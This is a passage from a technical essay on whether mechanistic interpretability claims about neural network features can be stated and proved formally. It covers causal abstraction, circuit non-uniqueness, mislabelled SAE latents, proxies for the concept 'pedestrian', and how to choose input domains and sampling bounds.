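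which shifts the base activation by the part of the difference that lies in one fixed subspace. A map like this has no room for a separate answer to each pair of texts. Whatever turns the shifted activation into "Bob" has to be in the network's remaining layers. In the Pythia experiments, agreement under linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

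The restriction is justified if the network stores $v$ linearly, which has to be tested empirically. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though they know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. If a linear search fails, either the variable is absent or the network stores it in some other form. An unrestricted search always succeeds, and nobody has a principled way to choose a restriction between these two extremes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes its title from this problem.

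Linear maps can also succeed when they shouldn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose another direction controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. Its value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". Let $\varphi$ assign to $v$ the direction halfway between these two directions. The activations for the man and the woman differ by 2 along the gender neuron, so copying the halfway coordinate from the woman to the man adds 1 to each component. The verb direction moves from −0.5 to 0.5, and "the man next to the counter" continues with "are". Gender appears to control the verb, which is false by construction. Sutter and colleagues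 also found such parasite features in practice, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Better metrics have not solved this so far. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a new metric with several safeguards, such as intervening on several variables at once, but notes that a sufficiently complex map can still pass.

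Geiger and colleagues reply differently, noting that the any-algorithm theorem resembles older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object implements almost any computation under a suitable mapping. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, since $\varphi$ gives real control over the outputs. But they argue that not every such implementation explains anything. A good explanation predicts behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of faces show the same relation by first comparing the faces within each pair, the child should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows.

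The Pythia maps fail this kind of test when the names change. The reply seems right only if "new cases" refers to a definite set, so a theorem built on it would need a formally defined domain that includes more than the texts used to fit $\varphi$. Geiger and colleagues also write that reversible networks could not learn the required maps. In the 2025 experiments, that is true of the algorithm that copies its first argument, but other algorithms gave high or perfect scores.

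### Counting the explanations

In a very small network, every circuit and every reading of it can be counted. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They listed every circuit in it and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each of these, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, a choice similar to the one with $p + q$ above. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

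Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be written as "($p$ or $q$) and not ($p$ and $q$)", or equally as "($p$ and not $q$) or ($q$ and not $p$)", and they counted 56 such formulas that could fit a network of this depth. They tried two and found 159 places in the network where one of them fit with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one place for each formula.

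As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This suggests that the problem is partly that the task is too simple, because XOR has only four possible inputs and they can't rule out many readings. A language model has far more to do, so one might hope that fewer readings would fit it.

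Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give some reason to doubt that a network fixes a single reading of its internals. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes a sentence with the recipient's name (indirect object identification), then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total, and share only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scores the right name above the wrong one 100% of the time.

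The model without the first circuit gets only 46% right, no better than chance, even though it still contains 93% of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the search can assemble a subnetwork that works alone but that the intact model doesn't rely on. Chen and colleagues think the first explanation is unlikely in general, because they also found a circuit of three connections, and the search still found a good circuit when any one of the three was excluded.

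Intervening on an otherwise intact model avoids some of this worry. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) intervened on three pretrained language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answer "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations from a simpler question, who the main character is, and the models then preferred "Simba". The method worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, and never with 12 random neurons.

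Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer alone. These included 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its original answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. The test is small, and switching one answer requires much less than implementing an algorithm. Still, the result supports the warning from Joshi and colleagues that a successful edit doesn't show that researchers have found *the* mechanism.

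A theorem is still possible. "Algorithm $A$ matches network $N$ under this $\varphi$ on this domain" is a definite statement, and it can be true of 159 maps at once. The further claim that "this is how the network does it" is harder to justify. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities and make identical predictions. Anyone who only wants to predict or control a network can perhaps accept several readings in the same way. The disagreement is more worrying when one reading has a variable for deception and another doesn't.

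### Theorems that do give uniqueness

Stronger assumptions can force a unique answer, or nearly. One result concerns the last layer of a language model, where the probability of the next token $y$ after a text $x$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))$. Here $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is a list of weights for the token. Suppose that a second model, with $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$ of the same dimension $d$, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. Comparing each token with a fixed reference token $y_0$ gives

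$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = \tilde f(x)\cdot\big(\tilde g(y)-\tilde g(y_0)\big)$$

Take $d$ tokens for which these differences are linearly independent, and stack the differences as the rows of matrices $G$ and $\tilde G$. Then $G f(x) = \tilde G \tilde f(x)$, so $\tilde f(x) = \tilde G^{-1} G f(x)$. The two models' final activations are the same up to a fixed linear map. *All or None* (2024) recovers this as a special case of a theorem that also covers models of different dimensions.

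A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens should easily supply the independent differences the theorem requires. But the theorem also requires exactly equal probabilities, which two separately trained models never have. Even where it applies, it fixes much less than a list of features. Anything that can be read off linearly in one model can be read off linearly in the other, but a linear map can stretch and mix the axes, so no particular direction stands out. Earlier layers may differ in any way that leaves the last layer unchanged. Interpretations do survive the change of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the fact that an algorithm that abstracts one model also abstracts any invertible re-coding of it, as long as the interventions are re-coded too.

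Singling out directions requires assumptions about the features themselves. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) assume that every activation is exactly a sum of feature directions with non-negative strengths. They also assume that only a bounded number of the $n$ features are present at once, that each is reasonably strong when present, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular. Features must also seldom occur together, so that among activations containing one feature, the share that also contain any given other is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under these conditions, the smallest set of directions is essentially unique, apart from order and scale, and any larger set that meets the same conditions only splits some of them.

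A second theorem in the same paper shows that a simplified version of the paper's training method finds every feature, with high probability and in a bounded number of steps, if the directions are also random, the features are about equally common and the SAE is wide enough. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as the overlap between features approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or one in 16.

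Real language almost certainly breaks the condition on overlap. With a million features, the limit would be one in 1,000. But a feature for "lion" is present only when "starts with L" is present too, so their overlap is 1, and the same is true of any specific concept and the general one that contains it. SAEs suffer from absorption in exactly these cases. Exact sums are also doubtful, because real SAEs leave so much of the activations unexplained. Chen and colleagues tried a practical variant of their method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its latents were more consistent across seeds than those of TopK, but consistency alone doesn't make them the model's own units.

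### Axioms for a valid interpretation

Instead of looking for the one correct interpretation, one can write down conditions that every acceptable interpretation must meet. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide a network into successive steps $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and an interpretation into matching steps $m_1, m_2, \dots$ that work on readable symbols. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after step $i$ into symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. The first of their four axioms requires the symbols to be right after every step:

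$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,\alpha_i(t_i \cdots t_1(x)) = m_i \cdots m_1(\alpha_0(x))\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the error one tolerates. The second axiom tests each step separately, starting from the network's actual activations. For the third and fourth, one replaces the first $i$ steps of the network, or step $i$ alone, with the interpretation, and the final output must stay the same. Checking the steps one at a time is not enough, because small errors can build up along the chain. Ordinary causal abstraction compares only the outputs, so the first two axioms are a real addition.

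Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems with 99.76% accuracy. Solving a 2-SAT problem means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$". Their formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, which makes 32 possible assignments. According to their interpretation, the first layer turns the text into a list of clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer check the list against various assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

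The researchers had two versions of what the 34 neurons do. In the simple version, a neuron turns on if at least one assignment from its own short list satisfies the formula. The other version describes each neuron with a decision tree. The simple version got the state of at least one neuron wrong for about 31% of formulas, the decision trees for about 18%. But when the researchers substituted each version for the corresponding part of the network, the simple one changed the final answer for only 0.3% of formulas and the decision trees for 1.3%. The axioms don't settle whether to prefer the version that better matches the neurons' states or the one that better preserves the network's answers.

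The results also depend on what counts as the same internal state. Palumbo and colleagues checked a well-known interpretation of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The error at the intermediate step was below 0.04% when they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, but 100% when they instead compared the states' values rounded to one decimal place.

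A deeper difficulty is that the axioms allow any $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, so the any-algorithm theorem holds here too. Suppose again that different inputs always have different activations, and take any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network. Let $\alpha_i$ look up which input an activation came from and return the algorithm's state for that input. Let $\gamma_i$ take a state and return the activation of some input that has it. All four axioms then hold with no error, because inputs in the same state lead to the same output.

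The 2-SAT interpretation is convincing because its translations are simple. $\alpha_1$ finds a clause by picking the closest match from a list of standard vectors, and $\alpha_2$ only thresholds each neuron at 0.5. But the four axioms don't require simplicity. One way to add this requirement is to accept an interpretation only if it shortens a proof about the network, as the work on compact proofs does. This would rule out a lookup table over all inputs, which would not shorten the proof.

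## Can the meaning of a feature be stated formally?

An interpretation can satisfy all four axioms even if its variables have misleading names. Misleading names are easy to rule out in the 2-SAT model because "clause" and "satisfiable" have exact definitions. But a theorem about a variable named "pedestrian" requires a formal condition for what counts as a pedestrian, and no choice of unit or alignment map provides one.

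### Defining a pedestrian

Car engineers ran into this problem when they began to use trained networks for driving. ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, assumes that engineers can specify completely what each piece of software must do, and then check the software against the specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through the standard's software requirements one by one to see which a trained network could meet.

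They try out a condition that should be sufficient for an image to show a pedestrian: it contains an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture. (It isn't a necessary condition, since a person in a wheelchair fails it.) In first-order logic they write it as

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Ped1}(I) \equiv\ & \mathrm{Object}(I) \wedge \exists\, l, l', t, a, a', h \in I:\ \mathrm{Leg}(l) \wedge \mathrm{Leg}(l') \wedge \mathrm{Torso}(t) \\ & \wedge \mathrm{Arm}(a) \wedge \mathrm{Arm}(a') \wedge \mathrm{Head}(h) \wedge \mathrm{Connected}(l, l', t, a, a') \wedge l \neq l' \wedge a \neq a'\end{aligned}$$

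where $I$ is the image and the small letters are parts of it. The logical symbols all have exact meanings. But to check the formula on an actual array of pixels we need definitions of $\mathrm{Leg}$, $\mathrm{Torso}$, $\mathrm{Arm}$ and $\mathrm{Head}$, and these are no easier to define than $\mathrm{Pedestrian}$ was. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem. One could go on to define a leg by a thigh, a knee and a shin, but the chain would have to end in conditions on pixels, and nobody knows how to write those by hand.

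The formula also omits two things from the prose version, and a proof checker could not detect either omission. The formula doesn't mention the standing posture, and it leaves the head out of the list of connected parts, so the head could be elsewhere in the picture.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest a specification language closer to the input, such as a wire-frame model of the body that a program can fit to an image. Such models have worked for detecting pedestrians, but training on examples determines part of each model, so part of the definition again comes from a finite list of cases. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein report the same conflict between ISO 26262 and perception in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). Salay and Czarnecki calculate that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods recommended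 by ISO 26262 still apply, even when people can read the implementation.

A definition may still be possible, since every trained pedestrian detector is itself an exact condition on pixels, written out in weights. But the grounding argument implies that there is no formal standard for deciding whether that condition is the right one.

### Borderline, unforeseen and unnamed cases

Definitions of everyday concepts fail for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

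Concepts such as "pedestrian" are vague because they have borderline cases. Someone stepping off a bicycle may or may not be a pedestrian yet, and a person walking behind a hedge disappears gradually. A formal definition can set a cutoff, for example that at least 200 pixels of the person must be visible. The theorem then depends on an arbitrary number, and it is false if the feature disagrees with the definition even once at 199 pixels. It is usually better to exclude borderline cases from the theorem, although this requires defining where they begin.

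Vagueness can also spoil conditions that seem to avoid the concept altogether. Salay and Czarnecki propose that a pedestrian classifier $F$ should give the same answer when the content of an image moves one pixel to the right:

$$F(\mathrm{moveRight}(I)) = F(I)$$

This condition doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but if it holds for every image, the classifier must give the same answer to all of them. Suppose each move shifts the image one pixel to the right and fills the empty column on the left with black. After 224 moves, an image 224 pixels wide is completely black, so $F(I)$ equals $F$ of the black image for every $I$. This is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. To repair the condition, we would have to add "as long as the pedestrian is still in the picture", which uses the undefined word "pedestrian".

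Open texture is a different problem. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in the 1940s for the possibility that an unforeseen case will arise for a concept that has no borderline cases in ordinary use. His examples included a cat that grows to a gigantic size. A humanoid robot crossing the road has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, so it satisfies the prose version of $\mathrm{Ped1}$, but that wording wasn't written to settle whether a car should treat the robot as a pedestrian. More careful definitions can reduce vagueness, but they can't provide for cases nobody has thought of. A formal predicate still has a value on every input in the domain, so it classifies such cases even though nobody considered how they should be classified.

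A feature may correspond to a concept that no human has named, which leaves no prose label to formalise. Defining its content as "whatever makes this latent active" doesn't help, because the theorem that the latent detects its content would then be true of every latent. But a concept without a name can still have an exact definition. The natural slope of a knot, for example, had no name before 2021, yet it has a short formula. An unnamed feature may therefore be easier to formalise than "pedestrian", if someone finds the formula.

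### Coffee and coffins

Labels written in ordinary language often fail for simpler reasons than these. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined latents from published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the labels.

One latent in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", so it is also active on "coffin". Its effects aren't limited to coffee either. Given a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the unaltered model continues with "coffin", but when Ronge and colleagues suppressed the latent, the model wrote "casket". A latent labelled "the word 'Morocco'" responds to "mor", and so also to "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as responding to discussions of climate change, is active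 on 96.67% of all tokens.

The claim that a latent is active exactly when its label applies can fail in two ways. The latent can be active where the label doesn't apply, as the coffin latent is, or inactive where the label does apply. A latent in layer 18 is labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", yet it is inactive on the word "coffee" by itself. It is active after phrases such as "cup of", even when the next word is "poison".

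Ronge and colleagues also found three latents, in different layers, that shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently. They took five coffee latents with different labels from layer 18 and chose ten terms to suit each label. The latents did not respond most strongly to the terms chosen for them, so the differences in the labels' wording didn't correspond to differences in activity.

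They picked their examples by hand, so the study can't tell us what share of labels are wrong. Other latents did well, including one for hypothetical phrases such as "would have" and another for coffee that was also active on German and Japanese text. And a wrong label is sometimes good news for proof: "the token is 'coff'" is an exact condition, which "refers to coffee" is not. (Features with content of that kind come up again later.)

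### Simulator parameters as a proxy

If the concept has no definition, one can replace it with a proxy, a formally defined stand-in. In driving, an obvious candidate is the simulator that produces artificial street scenes for training. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, start from the fact that a simulator has to be told where to put the pedestrians. Write $s$ for a configuration, the full list of settings for one scene, and $g(s)$ for the image that the simulator draws from it. The pedestrian claim then becomes

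$$\forall s \in S:\quad z_j(g(s)) > 0 \iff \mathrm{count}(s) \geq 1$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed configurations and $\mathrm{count}(s)$ is the number of pedestrians listed in $s$. Every symbol now has a definition. Girard-Satabin and colleagues apply the idea to a network's outputs rather than to latents. They ask for a perception network $p$ that recovers the configuration from the image to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

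$$\forall s \in S:\quad \| s - p(g(s)) \| \leq \varepsilon$$

This requirement can be too strong. If $s$ and $s'$ differ only in one pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van, the two images are identical, so $p$ gives the same answer for both. The pedestrian counts differ by 1, so for any $\varepsilon$ below one half that answer cannot be within $\varepsilon$ of both counts, and no network can meet the condition. To avoid this, one has to count only visible pedestrians and decide how many pixels make a pedestrian visible.

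A proof of this kind would cover every image the simulator can draw, far more than a test could. It would define a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws when its configuration lists one. The remaining error is the difference between these figures and people in the street. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that the simulated scenes must be realistic and varied enough. The prover would also need the simulator itself as a formula, which they leave to future work. Their example is a black-and-white grid in which a white pixel is an obstacle and the network must give a warning if one lies in the bottom half. They describe how to check this and postpone the results. However, "a white pixel in the bottom half" can be defined exactly without a simulator.

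### Regions of embedding space as a proxy

Language has no comparable simulator. Researchers who want to prove something about sentences usually turn each sentence into a vector and let a region of the vector space stand for a meaning. What gets lost on the way is the embedding gap. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe it with a chain of maps:

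$$\mathcal{P} \xrightarrow{\ e\ } \mathbb{R}^m \xrightarrow{\ f\ } \mathbb{R}^n \xrightarrow{\ u\ } \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the problem space, whose members are the things people care about, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of possible answers. The embedding $e$ turns a problem into a vector, the network $f$ turns that vector into another, and $u$ turns the result into an answer. A proof about a larger program that uses the network then needs three steps:

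1. The network $f$ has some property $\Xi$, stated about vectors.
2. Any network with property $\Xi$ gives, once $e$ and $u$ are attached, a solution with property $\Phi$, stated about problems and answers.
3. Any program that uses a solution with property $\Phi$ has the property that its users wanted.

Verification software handles step 1. Step 2 has to close the gap, and how hard that is depends on $\mathcal{P}$. Suppose an input can only be "Yes" or "No", coded as 0 and 1. To save time, verifiers often check the whole interval from 0 to 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97. A successful proof for the interval covers both real inputs, so the worst outcome is a false alarm at a meaningless value. But if $\mathcal{P}$ consists of sentences with a certain meaning, step 2 contains a predicate that nobody has defined.

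*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes attempts to prove that a small classifier correctly recognises when a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The classifier has layers of 128 and 2 neurons, and its input is a vector of 30 numbers that a language model has computed from the sentence. The researchers drew a cube around each of 3,400 such questions, extending 0.005 in each direction, and tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the cube. They succeeded for 89% of the cubes. They then generated 144,500 variants of the same questions, with typing errors and changed words, and found that all the cubes together contained only 2% of them. On a second task, recognising medical questions, they verified 98% of the cubes, which contained 10 of 11,209 variants. A single large box around all the positive examples held between a third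 and a half of the variants in each task, but they could not prove that the classifier was right throughout the box.

Casadio and colleagues got better results by fitting a box around each question and several reworded versions of it. These boxes contained 48% of the variants, even though the variants came from the same kinds of rewording used to shape the boxes. They could verify only 12% of the boxes at first, and 45% after training the classifier on the worst points in each box. For medical questions, the best combination of training and verifier verified 88% of the boxes, using boxes that contained 29% of the variants.

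Good engineering therefore narrows the gap, but a box can also contain the wrong sentences. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If its vector lies inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get it wrong. The theorem is still true for the infinitely many vectors in the box. The remaining error is the mismatch between the box and the meaning, which can only be estimated by sampling sentences and having people judge them.

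A box could represent a concept at a hidden layer in the same way. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard format for stating such properties can't refer to hidden neurons. One can get around this limitation of the tools by cutting the network off at the chosen layer and treating its activations as outputs.

### Labels from another model as a proxy

A third stand-in is a second network's judgement. Interpretability researchers already use one informally when a language model writes a label for a latent and then predicts from the label where the latent will be active. To make this formal, one would fix the labelling model's weights and its prompt, and let $M(x) = 1$ if it gives "yes" a probability above one half when asked whether text $x$ refers to coffee. Then

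$$z_j(x) > 0 \iff M(x) = 1$$

is an exact statement, and for a distribution of texts one could in principle prove a bound on how often it fails. The bound would be about the agreement of two networks. To reach human judgement $H(x)$ one adds the labelling model's own errors:

$$\Pr[z_j \text{ disagrees with } H] \leq \Pr[z_j \text{ disagrees with } M] + \Pr[M \text{ disagrees with } H]$$

If a proof shows that the first term on the right is at most 1%, and people who check a sample estimate the second at 4%, the latent disagrees with people on at most about 5% of texts. Only the 1% is proven. A 5% bound may also be useless for a rare concept. If one text in 1,000 mentions coffee, a latent that is never active disagrees with people on only 0.1% of texts. A useful bound has to treat the texts that mention coffee separately from the rest.

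Salay and Czarnecki say that a specification should cover a large set of cases, have a formal meaning, allow automated queries, and have limits that a person can grasp by examining it. A labelling network covers a large set of cases and has a formal meaning, but a person can't grasp its limits by examining it. Anyone who adopts it as a definition of "refers to coffee" has one more network to interpret. The proof would also be much longer, because it would have to cover both networks.

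### Does proof ever reach the world?

Each proxy leaves an error that no proof covers, and an old, general argument seems to apply here. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) doubted that proofs would do for software what they do for mathematics, partly because the specifications of real programs are complicated. They open with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how someone who proposes a precise definition to replace a vague intuition intends to show that the two are the same.

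In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that a program works with a model of the world that leaves most of the world out, and that its specification rests on a model too. A proof of correctness relates the program to the specification, but doesn't show that the model fits the world. Smith's example, which Ladkin (1996) also discusses in *Limiting Program Verification*, is the American early warning system that mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack in 1960. If the specification didn't account for the moon, software that met it would have raised the same alarm. In a more recent column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

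The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988, arguing that the idea of proving a running program correct is confused, because proofs apply to abstract objects and a running program is a physical process. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. All models simplify, but theorems about them still have dramatic consequences in the real world. Paulson gives $E = mc^2$ as an example.

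Paulson seems right about the general argument. It applies equally to bridges and payroll software, and nobody concludes from it that calculating the load on a bridge is pointless. Fetzer's version has a counterpart in neural networks, because verifiers often use exact real arithmetic while computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs on which the rounded network violates a property proved for the exact one. Verifying the computer's actual arithmetic can close that gap, but it is harder.

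The gap between a feature and its content is harder to close than the similar gap in most ordinary software. ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, receives five measurements, such as distances, angles and speeds. Its engineers could write down nine properties for it, including that it must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Instruments measure distance with a known error, so a proof about the numbers, combined with the size of that error, supports a claim about aircraft. For a feature like "pedestrian", the only measure is human judgement. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that engineers use ordinary programming whenever they can specify a task completely. Insofar as engineers follow this advice, they use networks for tasks that nobody has completely specified.

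### Partial conditions

A theorem doesn't need a complete definition of a concept. A sufficient condition identifies some cases that certainly belong to the concept, and a necessary condition excludes some that certainly don't. Salay and Czarnecki give the necessary condition that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. When a car's detector is unsure, a simple program could cautiously treat everything under eight feet as a pedestrian and still exclude lorries. Engineers can often replace the concept with a broader one that has a definition. Radar and ordinary programming can meet the specification "Detect every obstacle within 10 metres", and a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. The broader specification is inadequate only when the car must treat pedestrians differently from other obstacles, for instance when it can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

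The same method works for latents. Take two conditions that any latent for coffee should meet:

- It is active whenever the token is the word "coffee".
- It is inactive on every token of the word "coffin".

Both conditions are exact, and neither requires a definition of referring to coffee. The drinks latent fails the first and the coffin latent fails the second, so checking these two crude conditions would have exposed both wrong labels. We could add hundreds more, and a proof that a latent met them all on every text up to some length would support its label better than any sample of strong activations can. The latent could still fail to match its label on texts that none of the conditions cover, and it is much harder to think of exact and indisputable conditions for "deception" than for "coffee".

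### Degrees of truth

Since many concepts have borderline cases, one might give up the demand for a yes or a no. In fuzzy logic a membership function $\mu$ assigns each input a degree between 0 and 1, and a claim about a latent could take the form

$$\left| \frac{z_j(x)}{z_{\max}} - \mu(x) \right| \leq \varepsilon$$

with $z_{\max}$ as the latent's greatest strength. This does help with vagueness. The rule about moving an image by one pixel forced every classifier to give a constant answer, but a rule that each move may change the degree by at most 1/224 does not, because the small changes can add up to a whole step from 1 to 0 as the pedestrian leaves the picture.

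Fuzzy logic doesn't help with grounding. If we define the degree to which something is a pedestrian as the lowest of its degrees for legs, arms, torso and head, we still need a membership function for each of those, which someone has to stipulate or derive from data. One could show each image $x$ to ten people and set the degree $\mu(x) = 0.7$ when seven of them say "pedestrian", but this defines $\mu$ only for the images they have seen. Extending it to all images means training a network on their answers, which gives us the proxy from the second model again, except that it outputs degrees.

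A logic with a third value, "undefined", is a notation for partial conditions. It assigns "true" where a sufficient condition holds, "false" where a necessary condition fails, and "undefined" everywhere else. Unlike a membership function, it doesn't require anyone to choose a number for the humanoid robot.

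## Over which inputs would the theorem hold?

A claim whose terms are all exact can still be true of ordinary English and false of random strings of tokens, so a theorem also has to specify its inputs. Call an input a failure if the claim about the feature is false for it. If $D$ is a set of inputs, the theorem has the form

$$\forall x \in D:\quad x \text{ is not a failure}$$

and if $D$ is a probability distribution, it has the form

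$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,x \text{ is a failure}\,] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate one tolerates. People choose $D$ in roughly five ways.

| Domain | What a theorem would establish |
|---|---|
| Every possible input | No failures anywhere, even on noise |
| A small region around one example | No failures among near-copies of that example |
| A finite dataset | No failures on the listed inputs |
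| A distribution with a formula | A limit on the failure rate under that formula |
| The unknown distribution of real text or images | A limit on the failure rate in use, but only with some level of confidence, since the evidence has to come from samples |

### Every input, or the neighbourhood of one

Sometimes a theorem should cover every possible input. The small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, all of them meaningful. But most possible images and texts are noise. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) describes a network that classifies handwritten digits and should be confident whenever it answers 0 or 9. A verifier that searched the whole input space found counterexamples, but they were static, so they disprove the property while an engineer learns very little about digits from them. Noise may also break facts about features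 that hold on real text. For example, the theorem by Garg and colleagues on storing features assumes that at most $k$ are active at once, and a random string of tokens may exceed that limit.

What people would like is the set of reasonable inputs. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) asks what a reasonable input to a digit recogniser would be, finds this hard to define, and settles for a region around each test image $x_0$:

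$$\{\,x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \delta\,\}$$

The theorem could cover the images in which no pixel differs from a test image $x_0$ by more than $\delta$. This assumes that any image so close to a real one is also a reasonable input. For each such region, researchers use a verifier to try to prove that it contains no failures and an attack to search for one. The share of test images whose regions contain no failures then lies between the share for which the verifier succeeds and the share for which the attack finds nothing.

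Such regions became the standard domain in the field. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the general problem using one condition on inputs and another that defines unsafe outputs. The verifier has to decide whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. The input condition can in principle be anything, but people know how to write down very few interesting ones.

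The regions contain an enormous number of images but very little variety. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image may change by one brightness level, the region holds up to $3^{150{,}528}$ images, a number with about 72,000 digits, and a person couldn't tell any of them apart. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) found that adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that fool the network, can be much closer to a training image than a real test image is. A region large enough to include the next real image may therefore also contain failures, and the regions small enough to verify don't extend that far. The cubes that Casadio and colleagues drew around sentences had the same problem. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) adds that such distances make little sense for language or source code, and that even for images they don't cover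 changes as simple as a rotation.

One solution is to define the region by the network's internal activations. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) use activation patterns, which require certain neurons to be on and others off. Two images of a seven can be far apart in pixels and still share a pattern, so the region covers much more real data. A theorem over such a region would state that whenever these neurons are on and those are off, the network answers "seven", which is close to a theorem about features. But it can't show that real sevens produce this pattern, because the activations of the network under study determine which inputs are in the region.

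### Three hundred samples

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real text, but anyone can draw from it. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and we test $n$ inputs, drawn independently. The probability that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$ this is 4.9%, so if 300 random inputs produce no failure, we can exclude a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. In general we need

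$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

and for a failure rate of one in a million that comes to about 3 million inputs.

The 95% describes the test rather than the latent. A latent that fails at least 1% of the time will pass the test at most one time in 20, so someone who tests 1,000 such latents should expect up to about 50 to pass.

This theorem is valid and requires little formal specification. It doesn't need a formula for the distribution. It also doesn't need a formal condition for the feature's content, because a person can look at each of the 300 inputs and decide. Checking three million inputs, though, would take one person about four years of full-time work at ten seconds each. The proof never uses the network's weights and would apply equally well to a batch of light bulbs. Because the theorem is about sampling, it bounds how often the claim fails but doesn't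 show where or why.

It also lapses when the distribution changes. Suppose a pedestrian latent fails on half of all images taken in heavy rain, and such images make up 0.1% of the distribution we sampled. The failure rate is 0.05%, so the latent passes the 300-image test 86% of the time. In a city where 30% of the images show heavy rain, it fails on 15% of them. Something does carry over if no input is more than $K$ times as likely under the new distribution $Q$ as under the old one $D$:

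$$\Pr_{Q}[\text{failure}] \le K \cdot \Pr_{D}[\text{failure}]$$

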